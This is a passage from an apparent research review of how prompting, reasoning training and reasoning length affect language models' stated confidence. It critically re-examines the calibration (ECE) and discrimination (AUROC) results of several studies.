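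| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.345 → 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.231 |

Listing four guesses lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for every model on questions about science and misconceptions. It made no consistent difference on trivia questions, where the models were already fairly well calibrated.

The models showed little sign of also getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Instead of AUROC, Tian and colleagues computed accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20% and so on, and reported the area under that curve. This area rises with accuracy as well as with discrimination. With four guesses instead of one, the area fell for all five models on questions about misconceptions (from 0.545 to 0.455 for GPT-3.5) and changed in no consistent direction on science questions.

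Recalibration could have produced much of the gain from asking for four guesses on science questions. Fitting a one-parameter formula to GPT-3.5's single-guess confidences cut ECE from 0.234 to 0.084, close to the 0.065 from four guesses without fitting. On questions about misconceptions, the formula gave an ECE of 0.256, compared with 0.203 for four guesses.

Tian and colleagues also tried step-by-step reasoning on GPT-3.5 and concluded that it does not improve calibration, but this depends on which prompt it is compared with. Their step-by-step prompt asked for the confidence in a second message, and its ECE on trivia was 0.110, worse than the 0.068 of the single-reply prompt. However, a two-message prompt that asked for a single guess without reasoning had an ECE of 0.131. Compared with that prompt, reasoning lowered ECE slightly on all three sets of questions. Using two messages raised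 ECE more than reasoning lowered it.

### Four prompts on an older model

Xiong and colleagues compared more kinds of structure. The table shows their results for GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt, step-by-step reasoning, a confidence at each step (multiplied together to give the final confidence), and several guesses. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Questions | Plain | Step by step | Confidence per step | Several guesses |
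|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 28% / 0.66 / 0.65 | 80% / 0.10 / 0.55 | 76% / 0.22 / 0.60 | 23% / 0.20 / 0.59 |
| Working out dates | 47% / 0.48 / 0.65 | 73% / 0.23 / 0.57 | 64% / 0.26 / 0.72 | 33% / 0.26 / 0.74 |
| Multi-step general knowledge | 66% / 0.26 / 0.53 | 68% / 0.22 / 0.60 | 69% / 0.17 / 0.59 | 61% / 0.14 / 0.61 |
| Professional law | 46% / 0.44 / 0.50 | 52% / 0.37 / 0.49 | 50% / 0.27 / 0.49 | 42% / 0.17 / 0.59 |
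| Business ethics | 67% / 0.23 / 0.55 | 61% / 0.30 / 0.56 | 62% / 0.27 / 0.60 | 67% / 0.12 / 0.73 |
| Average | 51% / 0.41 / 0.58 | 67% / 0.24 / 0.55 | 64% / 0.24 / 0.60 | 45% / 0.18 / 0.65 |

Step-by-step reasoning changed ECE almost entirely by changing accuracy. On maths, accuracy rose by 52 points and ECE fell by 56. On business ethics, accuracy fell by 6 points and ECE rose by 7. In all five sets the two changes match to within 4 points, as they would if confidence had hardly moved. Xiong and colleagues looked at the confidences directly and found that they stayed between 80% and 100%. AUROC did not improve on average. (For dates with the plain prompt, another table in their paper gives an AUROC of 0.57 instead of 0.65, in which case reasoning made no difference there.)

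With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the maths problems right and gave 100% confidence on every problem. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its AUROC could be no better than 0.5 because all its answers had the same confidence.

Asking for a confidence at each step had mixed effects. On law questions, it lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.27 compared with plain step-by-step reasoning, while AUROC stayed at 0.49. This pattern would be expected if multiplying the step confidences simply lowered every final confidence. On date questions, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72, possibly because the product shrinks with more steps, so confidence falls on longer and perhaps harder problems even if the model rates every step alike.

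Asking for several guesses worked differently, because it lowered the model's stated confidence. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence on maths was at most 43%, whereas the model's stated confidence is usually 80% or more. But the prompt asks for guesses without working, and GPT-3.5 solved 23% of the maths problems this way, compared with 80% when it reasoned first, a loss of accuracy that an overseer would be unlikely to accept.

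The best evidence that listing guesses can improve discrimination comes from questions on business ethics. Accuracy was 67% with both the plain prompt and the list, but AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with the list. AUROC also rose on law and general knowledge, though it fell on maths. Tian and colleagues found no comparable improvement, but their measure mixes discrimination with accuracy, so the two results may not conflict. All the prompts helped less when Xiong and colleagues tested them on GPT-4.

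### The same prompts on reasoning models

Mei and colleagues tested the same four kinds of prompt on four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They used five benchmarks, ranging from school science to graduate-level science and obscure facts. On average across the models, the choice of prompt made almost no difference to accuracy or ECE. They attribute this to the models reasoning without being prompted to.

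The prompts produced similar results partly because every model scored above 90% on two of the five benchmarks, which left little room for ECE to change. Opposite changes in different models also offset each other in the averages. When asked for five guesses, three models had lower ECE at roughly the same accuracy, while Claude became less accurate and less well calibrated. Most of the multiple-choice questions had fewer than five options, so only the open factual questions tested this prompt fairly. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their comparison doesn't show whether any prompt changed discrimination.

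The step-by-step condition has another problem. The published sample prompt instructs the model to analyse the question step by step and then reply with only the answer and a number. A reasoning model can follow both instructions by producing hidden reasoning before it replies, but an ordinary model cannot.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, allows a direct test of Mei and colleagues' explanation. It tested two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and the open gpt-oss-20B. It ran 500 questions from each of three benchmarks five times, covering academic questions with ten options, open trivia and grade-school maths. One condition added "Let's think step by step" to a plain prompt, another added practice rounds, and a third added both. Cells again give accuracy, ECE and AUROC, averaged over the three benchmarks.

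| Model | Plain | Step by step | Practice rounds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% / 0.534 / 0.565 | 68% / 0.231 / 0.656 | 37% / 0.474 / 0.606 | 67% / 0.176 / 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% / 0.452 / 0.558 | 81% / 0.151 / 0.663 | 51% / 0.412 / 0.651 | 79% / 0.118 / 0.672 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75% / 0.159 / 0.721 | 76% / 0.179 / 0.736 | 76% / 0.149 / 0.692 | 76% / 0.139 / 0.701 |
| o3-mini | 87% / 0.101 / 0.720 | 87% / 0.105 / 0.712 | 87% / 0.080 / 0.684 | 87% / 0.087 / 0.684 |

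The instruction to reason cut ECE by more than half in the ordinary models and slightly raised it in the reasoning models, as Mei and colleagues' explanation predicts. High accuracy can't fully explain why the reasoning models didn't benefit. With the plain prompt, gpt-oss-20B answered only 66% of the academic questions correctly, so it had plenty of room to improve. The instruction raised its accuracy to 68% and its ECE from 0.234 to 0.242.

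For the ordinary models, the maths results repeat the pattern in GPT-3.5. Llama's accuracy rose from 13% to 85% and its ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.133, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.538 to 0.569. On trivia, reasoning changed the accuracy of Llama and Gemma by less than 2 points, but it raised AUROC from 0.650 to 0.733 in Llama and from 0.579 to 0.665 in Gemma. The change in accuracy can't explain that improvement. Written reasoning therefore sometimes helps a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones, at least on factual recall and in models that would otherwise answer at once.

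### Scored practice rounds

Practice rounds are Fang and colleagues' own addition. Before the test, the model plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each question has four options, and the model gives an answer with a confidence c. It receives a score that depends on whether it was right:

$$s_{\text{right}}=\log_2(4c),\qquad s_{\text{wrong}}=\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}$$

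Scores are multiplied by 30 for display. An answer given at 90% confidence gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong, while one given at 99% gains 60 or loses 187. A guess at 25% scores zero either way. This is a *proper* scoring rule because the expected score is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the model's true chance of being right. The researchers then place the record of all 50 rounds at the top of every test prompt.

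Practice and step-by-step reasoning together reduced average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. Reasoning alone reduced it to 0.166, about four fifths of the improvement. Adding practice to reasoning lowered average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677. For Gemma on trivia, practice reduced ECE from 0.153 to 0.075 while AUROC stayed at about 0.66, which looks like a uniform shift in confidence. In the two reasoning models, practice without the step-by-step instruction also lowered both ECE and AUROC. Practice raised AUROC in the ordinary models when they answered without reasoning.

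The scoring rule seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler one that awards c − ¼ for a right answer and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. This rule isn't proper, although they describe it as such. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score is (2q − 1)(c − ¼), so whenever q is above one half the best policy is to state the highest confidence allowed. A model that responded to the incentives would therefore become more overconfident under this rule, but ECE differed by only 0.011 on average between the two rules, over two models and two benchmarks. Ten rounds also worked about as well as fifty. The models are more likely responding to direct feedback than to the scoring incentives. After each round, the record shows whether the model is overconfident, and the prompt asks it to adjust accordingly.

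Fang and colleagues say their method needs no marked answers, but the game uses 50 of them. They compared the game with other prompts but not with a recalibration formula fitted on the same 50 rounds, which would be the natural comparison because the method mostly shifts confidence. One result favours the game over a formula. Its benefit mostly carried over from the practice questions to test questions of a different kind, whereas Shen found that the best correction varies a great deal between kinds of question.

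### Several estimates of one probability

A related prompt asks for several estimates of the same probability instead of several answers. Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (October 2026) tested this in 15 setups, with models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each item had a caption, a statement about the scene and new information that made the statement more or less likely. For example, the caption might describe a man on a ladder, the statement might be that he is painting a house, and the new information might be that he is holding a brush. The model gave either a single probability or five estimates with weights adding up to 1, and Jhang averaged the five estimates.

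The five-estimate prompt reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in all 15 setups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It also tended to make the models less responsive to the new information, which moved the probability in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average when the prompt asked for a single estimate. Asking for five changed that movement by between −13.7 and +0.5 points.

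Some of that loss comes from the averaging. In 14 of the 15 setups, the estimate with the greatest weight moved further than the weighted average did. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the weighted average moved 2.9 points less than a single estimate did, while the top-weighted estimate moved 0.6 points more.

These items have a correct direction but no correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether calibration improved. An overconfident model would probably be better calibrated if it gave fewer extreme answers. But if the prompt moves every probability towards the middle by the same rule, recalibration with a slope below 1 would have the same effect.

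### A model's own ability or general difficulty

Many of these gains in ECE came without better discrimination, possibly because a model has little information about its own weaknesses for a prompt to elicit. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own ability on a question or only how hard the question is for models in general. The study tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. Each model answered yes or no to whether it could solve the problem, rather than giving a percentage.

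Moran and Whiting first treated each yes or no answer as the result of comparing a hidden difficulty score with a threshold, and estimated how closely different models' scores agreed. On factual questions, a single shared scale explained most of the variation. The models ranked the questions in much the same order and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

Moran and Whiting then compared models two at a time. Suppose Claude's self-assessment is that it can answer a question, and Gemini's is that it can't. If confidence reflects individual ability, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. They measured this with a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance. The correlation was barely above zero, and it disappeared once they accounted for overall differences in accuracy and confidence between the models. Claude's self-assessments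 predicted Gemini's results about as well as Claude's own.

Mathematics looked like an exception only in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it in their chain of thought and then reported how it went. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it.

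The exclusion matters for scaffolds because, if a model judges only general difficulty, a prompt that asks for caution can only shift its threshold uniformly. A scaffold that makes the model attempt the problem produces new evidence about that attempt. It shouldn't matter to an overseer that this evidence comes from working on the problem rather than from introspection. The study also used yes-or-no judgments, so it doesn't rule out finer distinctions in the percentages that models state after answering.

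Other evidence suggests that the models' behaviour can contain a good deal of information about their errors that a single stated number leaves out. A simple statistical classifier that used surface features of the models' reasoning about their confidence predicted success better than the typical model's own yes or no on three of the six benchmarks. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve each maths problem five times, step by step, the share of attempts that agreed separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for the confidence the model stated after a single attempt.

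### Older and current models

In models that answer immediately by default, prompting for reasoning lowers ECE, mostly by raising accuracy, and can improve discrimination on factual questions. Current models already reason by default, so telling them to think step by step should no longer count as a calibration method. Candidate lists and scored practice can still change the confidence that reasoning models state. However, the AUROC results for practice give no reason to expect better error detection, and Mei and colleagues' results for lists don't measure it. The reasoning models in those comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Jhang's experiment includes much newer models but has no correct probabilities to compare their answers with, so it can't show whether these findings hold for them.

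## Experiments on how long and in what way a model reasons

Current models reason without being told to, so researchers studying how reasoning affects confidence have to vary something other than the instruction to reason. They vary whether developers trained the model to reason at length, what the reasoning contains, or how much of it the model may write. Models trained to reason are usually better calibrated than ordinary ones, but letting them reason longer sometimes makes them more overconfident.

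### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

The strongest case that reasoning improves calibration comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. It compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two factual and four multiple-choice. The prompt told the model to reason to an answer, assess its confidence step by step, and then choose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). The paper reports that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

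The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning improves accuracy only a little on them. The table shows three of the pairs on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and NonambigQA, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model.

| Pair | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
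| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 72% / 0.129 / 0.769 → 73% / 0.042 / 0.782 | 52% / 0.297 / 0.720 → 49% / 0.195 / 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81% / 0.084 / 0.675 → 82% / 0.029 / 0.777 | 64% / 0.246 / 0.643 → 57% / 0.209 / 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 72% / 0.130 / 0.749 → 69% / 0.104 / 0.763 | 51% / 0.302 / 0.721 → 45% / 0.288 / 0.743 |

In the prompt experiments on GPT-3.5, ECE fell only because accuracy rose. Here ECE improved even though accuracy often fell, so the stated confidence must have changed. Some of the AUROC gains are small, though. When the researchers resampled the questions, R1-Distill's AUROC on TriviaQA varied by about 0.02, which is more than its advantage over Qwen2.5.

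The count of 33 needs correcting. The paper's tables give QwQ and the reasoning mode of Qwen3 identical figures on all six question sets, so one of them must have the other's results. Without either one of these models, 30 comparisons remain, and the reasoning model does better on every measure in 26 of them. The paper acknowledges three exceptions but misses a fourth, on a mathematics set where R1-Distill had an ECE of 0.105 and Qwen2.5 had 0.094. The duplication casts more doubt on Qwen3's exact figures than on whether reasoning improved its calibration. In a separate run where models chose a verbal label with no number attached, Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with reasoning on and 0.169 with it off.

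The three exceptions the paper acknowledges are all lower AUROCs on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one. The paper calls this an unearned advantage. The lower figure is still a good sign of error for an overseer, but this signal disappears when the questions are open-ended.

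How the model expresses its confidence also matters. When the researchers asked for a bare number instead of a range, calibration generally got worse for both kinds of model, and the reasoning model had the higher ECE in three of eight comparisons on factual questions. Its AUROC was higher in all eight, by 0.05 to 0.15. For R1-Distill, using ranges improved ECE a lot and AUROC a little, while using a bare number did roughly the reverse. The advantage in discrimination is therefore more robust than the one in calibration, although the paper presents its finding mainly as one about calibration.

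### What the reasoning contains

To see how confidence develops, the researchers stopped each piece of reasoning at every tenth of its length and made the model answer immediately. Calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily with each later cut in the reasoning models, but showed no consistent improvement in the ordinary models. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before they had written anything. This last result seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning raised AUROC on trivia in two ordinary models. The two experiments used different models and different ways of stating confidence, which may or may not explain the discrepancy.

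In one example, R1-Distill was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point where its reasoning was cut off. Its confidence fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, rose when the reasoning ruled him out, and was highest after a final check.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill's reasoning in one of three ways and had the model answer from the edited version. They deleted the model's assessment of its own confidence, had GPT-4.1 remove hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", or had GPT-4.1 cut every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

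| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% / 0.042 / 0.782 | 49% / 0.195 / 0.749 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 72% / 0.063 / 0.763 | 49% / 0.187 / 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 73% / 0.109 / 0.837 | 50% / 0.262 / 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73% / 0.161 / 0.734 | 50% / 0.341 / 0.728 |
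| No reasoning | 70% / 0.150 / 0.689 | 46% / 0.359 / 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives from the reasoning hurt the results most. Without them, reasoning left ECE on TriviaQA slightly worse than no reasoning did, though it kept part of the gain in AUROC. Deleting the model's explicit assessment of its confidence made little difference, which suggests that scaffolds that only tell the model to reflect on its confidence may not help much.

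Without hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident, but its AUROC rose. It now stated almost only 95% or 65% confidence, and the 95% answers were generally right. The paper attributes the higher AUROC to the use of just two levels. That can't be the whole explanation, because ties count as half, so merging levels raises AUROC only if the finer distinctions ranked answers worse than chance. GPT-4.1 may also have removed doubt more thoroughly where it could identify the answer as correct. Under either explanation, the hedges seem to have lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

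The paper's published example of reasoning without alternatives also lacks the hedging phrases and is much shorter. Some of the main result's rise in ECE, from 0.042 to 0.161, may therefore come from the missing hedges, since removing hedges alone raised ECE to 0.109. The drop in AUROC is better evidence that the alternatives matter, because removing hedges alone raised AUROC.

The three ordinary models that imitated R1-Distill's style from examples improved in both ECE and AUROC on both factual sets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. However, the baseline prompt asked for the confidence in a second message, and GLM-4 did better when it gave its answer and confidence in a single reply (ECE 0.084, AUROC 0.675). Compared with the single-reply prompt, the examples still improved both metrics for GLM-4 and EXAONE-3.5, but they lowered Qwen2.5's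 AUROC on NonambigQA from 0.720 to 0.696.

### Obscure facts

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of making a reasoning model. Developers can fine-tune an ordinary model on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, as DeepSeek did to make R1-Distill. They can also then train the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, as the makers of Skywork-OR1 did with R1-Distill. The table covers one such series of 32-billion-parameter models and adds the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The questions come from AIME, a mathematics competition; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, which has obscure factual ones. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

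| Model | AIME | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 10% / 0.752 / 0.695 | 39% / 0.411 / 0.603 | 5% / 0.623 / 0.615 |
| R1-Distill (fine-tuned) | 66% / 0.240 / 0.813 | 63% / 0.217 / 0.798 | 7% / 0.702 / 0.611 |
| Skywork-OR1 (then reinforcement learning) | 51% / 0.183 / 0.928 | 64% / 0.174 / 0.790 | 7% / 0.624 / 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 23% / 0.570 / 0.798 | 49% / 0.354 / 0.719 | 21% / 0.515 / 0.695 |
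| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 68% / 0.136 / 0.942 | 69% / 0.082 / 0.793 | 30% / 0.324 / 0.705 |

On mathematics and science, much of the fall in ECE again comes from higher accuracy. But AUROC also rose, and Skywork-OR1 had a lower ECE on the AIME than R1-Distill even though it solved fewer problems. The AIME sets contain only 60 problems, and Zeng and colleagues ran the models on them five times.

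On obscure facts, fine-tuning made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning only restored it to its original level. The reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. Over SimpleQA and a second factual set, Qwen2.5 left 2,492 questions unanswered and R1-Distill left 76. Since ECE covers only the questions a model attempts, some of R1-Distill's poor score could come from questions that Qwen2.5 skipped. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the two on questions both had attempted, and R1-Distill still had the worse ECE, 0.640 against 0.591. Only the large DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated on facts than its non-reasoning counterpart.

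The same two models, R1-Distill and Qwen2.5, differed greatly in the opposite direction on TriviaQA. One reason is that SimpleQA is harder. Both models know about 70% of the TriviaQA answers and almost none of the SimpleQA answers, so high confidence hurts calibration far less on TriviaQA. The other reason is probably the format of the confidence rating. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. When *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* asked for a bare number, R1-Distill's advantage in ECE shrank on TriviaQA (0.184 against 0.195 for Qwen2.5) and disappeared on NonambigQA.

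### Giving a model more room to reason

These comparisons are between models with different training. To test the amount of reasoning alone, researchers vary how much a single model writes. A simple method is to add the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop, so it continues. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* used this method, found that calibration did not reliably improve, and concluded that the quality of reasoning matters more than the quantity.

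Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used the same method on the same R1-Distill model and got a more favourable result. On 270 questions, they started with no reasoning, which gave an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), AUROC reached 0.80, as average confidence fell to about 80% on wrong answers but stayed near 95% on right ones. On factual questions, where accuracy hardly changed, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, and forcing the model to reason for longer continued to help.

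The experiments' different baselines explain a good part of the disagreement. R1-Distill writes a few hundred words about a trivia question without any forcing, so most of Podolak and Verma's gain comes from reasoning that the other experiment's baseline already included. Podolak and Verma also measured AUROC, while the other experiment measured the Brier score. 126 factual questions are too few to show whether the gains beyond the natural stopping point are real.

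Podolak and Verma also compared reasoning with sampling, using about the same amount of text for each. They had the model answer each question ten times without reasoning and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This took about 220 tokens per question and gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the confidence stated after 200 tokens of reasoning. The sampled answers were right less often (37% against 55%), so an overseer would have to choose between more accurate answers and better warnings about wrong ones.

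Mei and colleagues tested the largest commercial models in this group of experiments, setting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini to low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points, averaged over the two models. If confidence had not changed, the ECE of an overconfident model would have fallen by about as much as accuracy rose, so confidence probably rose by around 5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose, and ECE increased by more than accuracy did. Across all the question sets, high effort produced more answers with confidence above 85%, often without a matching gain in accuracy.

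Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. On these, high effort raised ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, which they take as evidence that deeper reasoning reinforces mistakes. But ECE can rise on such questions even when a model stays perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, then answers them at high effort with 75% confidence and gets 75 right. Its calibration is perfect both times, but on the 25 questions it gets wrong both times, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals confidence and rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The SimpleQA result is more reliable because it includes right answers. They don't report AUROC, however, so that result may reflect only a shift in confidence that recalibration could undo.

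*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is more critical of long reasoning. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, whose scientists mark many of their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess the hidden label. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The labels it chose were on average 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. On a second set, about whether substances and exposures cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned at all.

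These numbers measure how well the model judges the experts' confidence, not how well it judges its own. A model could overrate the evidence for a climate finding and still correctly express low confidence in the label it chose. With 300 statements, the rise from 41.7% to 45.0% could easily be chance, although the later drop is larger. The experiment also varied the budget for only one model. Lacombe and colleagues found that letting the same model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%, and they conclude that information matters more than reasoning. But the climate reports print each label directly after its sentence, so the model may have found the answers in its search.

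Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, make the most general form of the claim that confidence grows faster than accuracy as reasoning gets longer. They wrote 47 trick questions and tested Llama 3.1 8B on them with four prompts, ranging from "answer directly" to a request to explore several approaches and check the work. They report that ECE was worst when the model gave a two- or three-sentence explanation. Only 574 of 1,368 responses, including some from a larger model that they ran without reasoning, contained a usable answer and confidence.

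Their figures are also inconsistent, with an ECE at every level that is impossibly small for the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Implied mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0.493 | 95% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 0.249 | 98% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 0.336 | 99% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 0.245 | 98% | 0.015 |

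If the accuracies and gaps are right, the ECEs are wrong. In that case, confidence stayed close to 100% while accuracy rose by 28 points, so overconfidence halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, which is the opposite of drift.

These experiments differ from comparisons of long and short reasoning that a model produced of its own accord. In one such comparison, Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower confidence on science questions. Models reason longer on hard questions, so this pattern would appear even if every extra token helped. The pattern still suggests that length is a usable warning sign, since an overseer can see how much a model wrote before knowing whether it was right.

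### Where more reasoning helps

The experiments' results are more consistent than the papers' titles make them seem. In mathematics and science, reasoning can produce evidence about the answer, such as a failed check, two methods that give different results, or a computed value that isn't among the options. More effort on GPQA therefore improved both accuracy and calibration. When a question requires recalling a fact, a model can compare the candidate answers it recalls, which helps on quiz questions, but reasoning cannot retrieve a date the model never learned. On SimpleQA, more effort mainly raised confidence.

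At first, the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount. Going from no reasoning to a few hundred words that consider alternatives brings most of the gain in discrimination. Beyond that, the benefit seems to depend on whether the extra reasoning still makes answers more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with the number of parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 did not have the problems on factual questions that smaller related models had.

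A recalibration formula fitted at one level of effort may therefore be wrong at another, so an overseer who raises a model's reasoning allowance should refit the formula. The commercial reasoning models in the experiments on effort date from early 2025, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in late-2026 models.

### Why written reasoning changes confidence

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, so a confidence stated after the reasoning depends on what that reasoning contained. To test how strong this dependence is, Podolak and Verma had a second model read R1-Distill's reasoning and predict its final answer and confidence. The predicted confidences were very similar to the ones R1-Distill stated. Podolak and Verma conclude that the stated confidence summarises the alternatives that came up in the reasoning, and that R1-Distill has no separate,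 hidden estimate of its certainty.

This conclusion is too strong. In the paper's own test, R1-Distill's confidence on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.66 without any reasoning, so it carried some information before the model wrote anything. The second model may also have known some of the answers. But the result fits the editing experiment, in which removing alternatives hurt discrimination. If a model's confidence reflects its written reasoning, a scaffold can improve that confidence by getting the model to write out real alternatives, and can distort it just as easily by filling the reasoning with support for one answer.

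Models may also give too much credit to text they have written themselves. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models multiple-choice questions with an option already chosen, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The choice appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Models that gave a percentage rated the same choice 18 percentage points higher on average when it appeared as their own reply. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

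Presenting a model's answer as the user's is an easy way to lower the model's confidence in it, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend doing so. However, they tested every option in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any drop in confidence would have improved calibration. They also tested answers without reasoning. It is plausible that a model would similarly favor a long argument of its own, but their experiment supports this only by analogy.

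Hiremath and Hiremath propose that models stop searching too early. In their account, the first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis, the rest of the reasoning is more likely than not to agree with it, and confidence rises with the amount of agreement. They conclude that confidence must grow as reasoning gets longer while the chance of being right stays fixed. Their argument assumes its conclusion, because the hypothesis in their model can never change. Real models can revise a hypothesis midway, as Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge. In their own data, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, and R1-Distill's confidence about Cleisthenes went down as well as up. Their best evidence for early commitment is a logic question that Llama got wrong with full confidence both without reasoning and after a brief explanation. Early commitment probably happens on some questions, particularly when the reasoning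 is short and includes no alternative.

Zeng and colleagues worry, conversely, that training on reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to spot. They base this on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. It fell from 0.959 to 0.753 on the AIME between Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill. But a random ranking's score on this measure equals the share of answers that are wrong, which fell from 90% to 34%. Qwen2.5 was therefore barely above chance, while R1-Distill was far above it. AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 over the same step, which correctly shows that discrimination improved. Reasoning could still hide errors from an overseer by making wrong answers more persuasive, but these figures don't show that it makes them harder for the model to detect.

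### Confidence before and after reasoning

If reasoning supplies evidence about an answer, then confidence before it and confidence after it are estimates of different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, build a training method on this distinction:

$$p_{\text{before}}=P(\text{right}\mid\text{question}),\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(\text{right}\mid\text{question, reasoning, answer})$$

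The first is the share of attempts at a question that would succeed, and the second is the chance that one particular attempt did. In one of their examples, a model gave itself an 80% chance on a problem about the spread of flu. It then reached an equation with no whole-number solution, although the question required one, so it guessed 14, incorrectly, and lowered its confidence to 30%. Both figures could have been reasonable when the model stated them.

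The method makes the model state both confidences. During training, the model attempts each question 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 on every attempt, and the target for the second is 1 on successful attempts and 0 on the others. The reward for each confidence is 1 minus its squared distance from the target, and the model also gets a reward for a correct answer. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, along with versions that stated only one confidence. The table cells give ECE and AUROC on held-out problems.

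| What the training rewards | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.162 / 0.528 |
| Right answers and confidence before reasoning | 0.070 / 0.681 | 0.023 / 0.508 |
| Right answers and confidence after reasoning | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.029 / 0.807 |
| Right answers and both confidences | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.022 / 0.797 |

On nearly every problem, the 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning gave a value close to its overall accuracy, which explains its low ECE and chance-level AUROC. Confidence stated after reasoning was far better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

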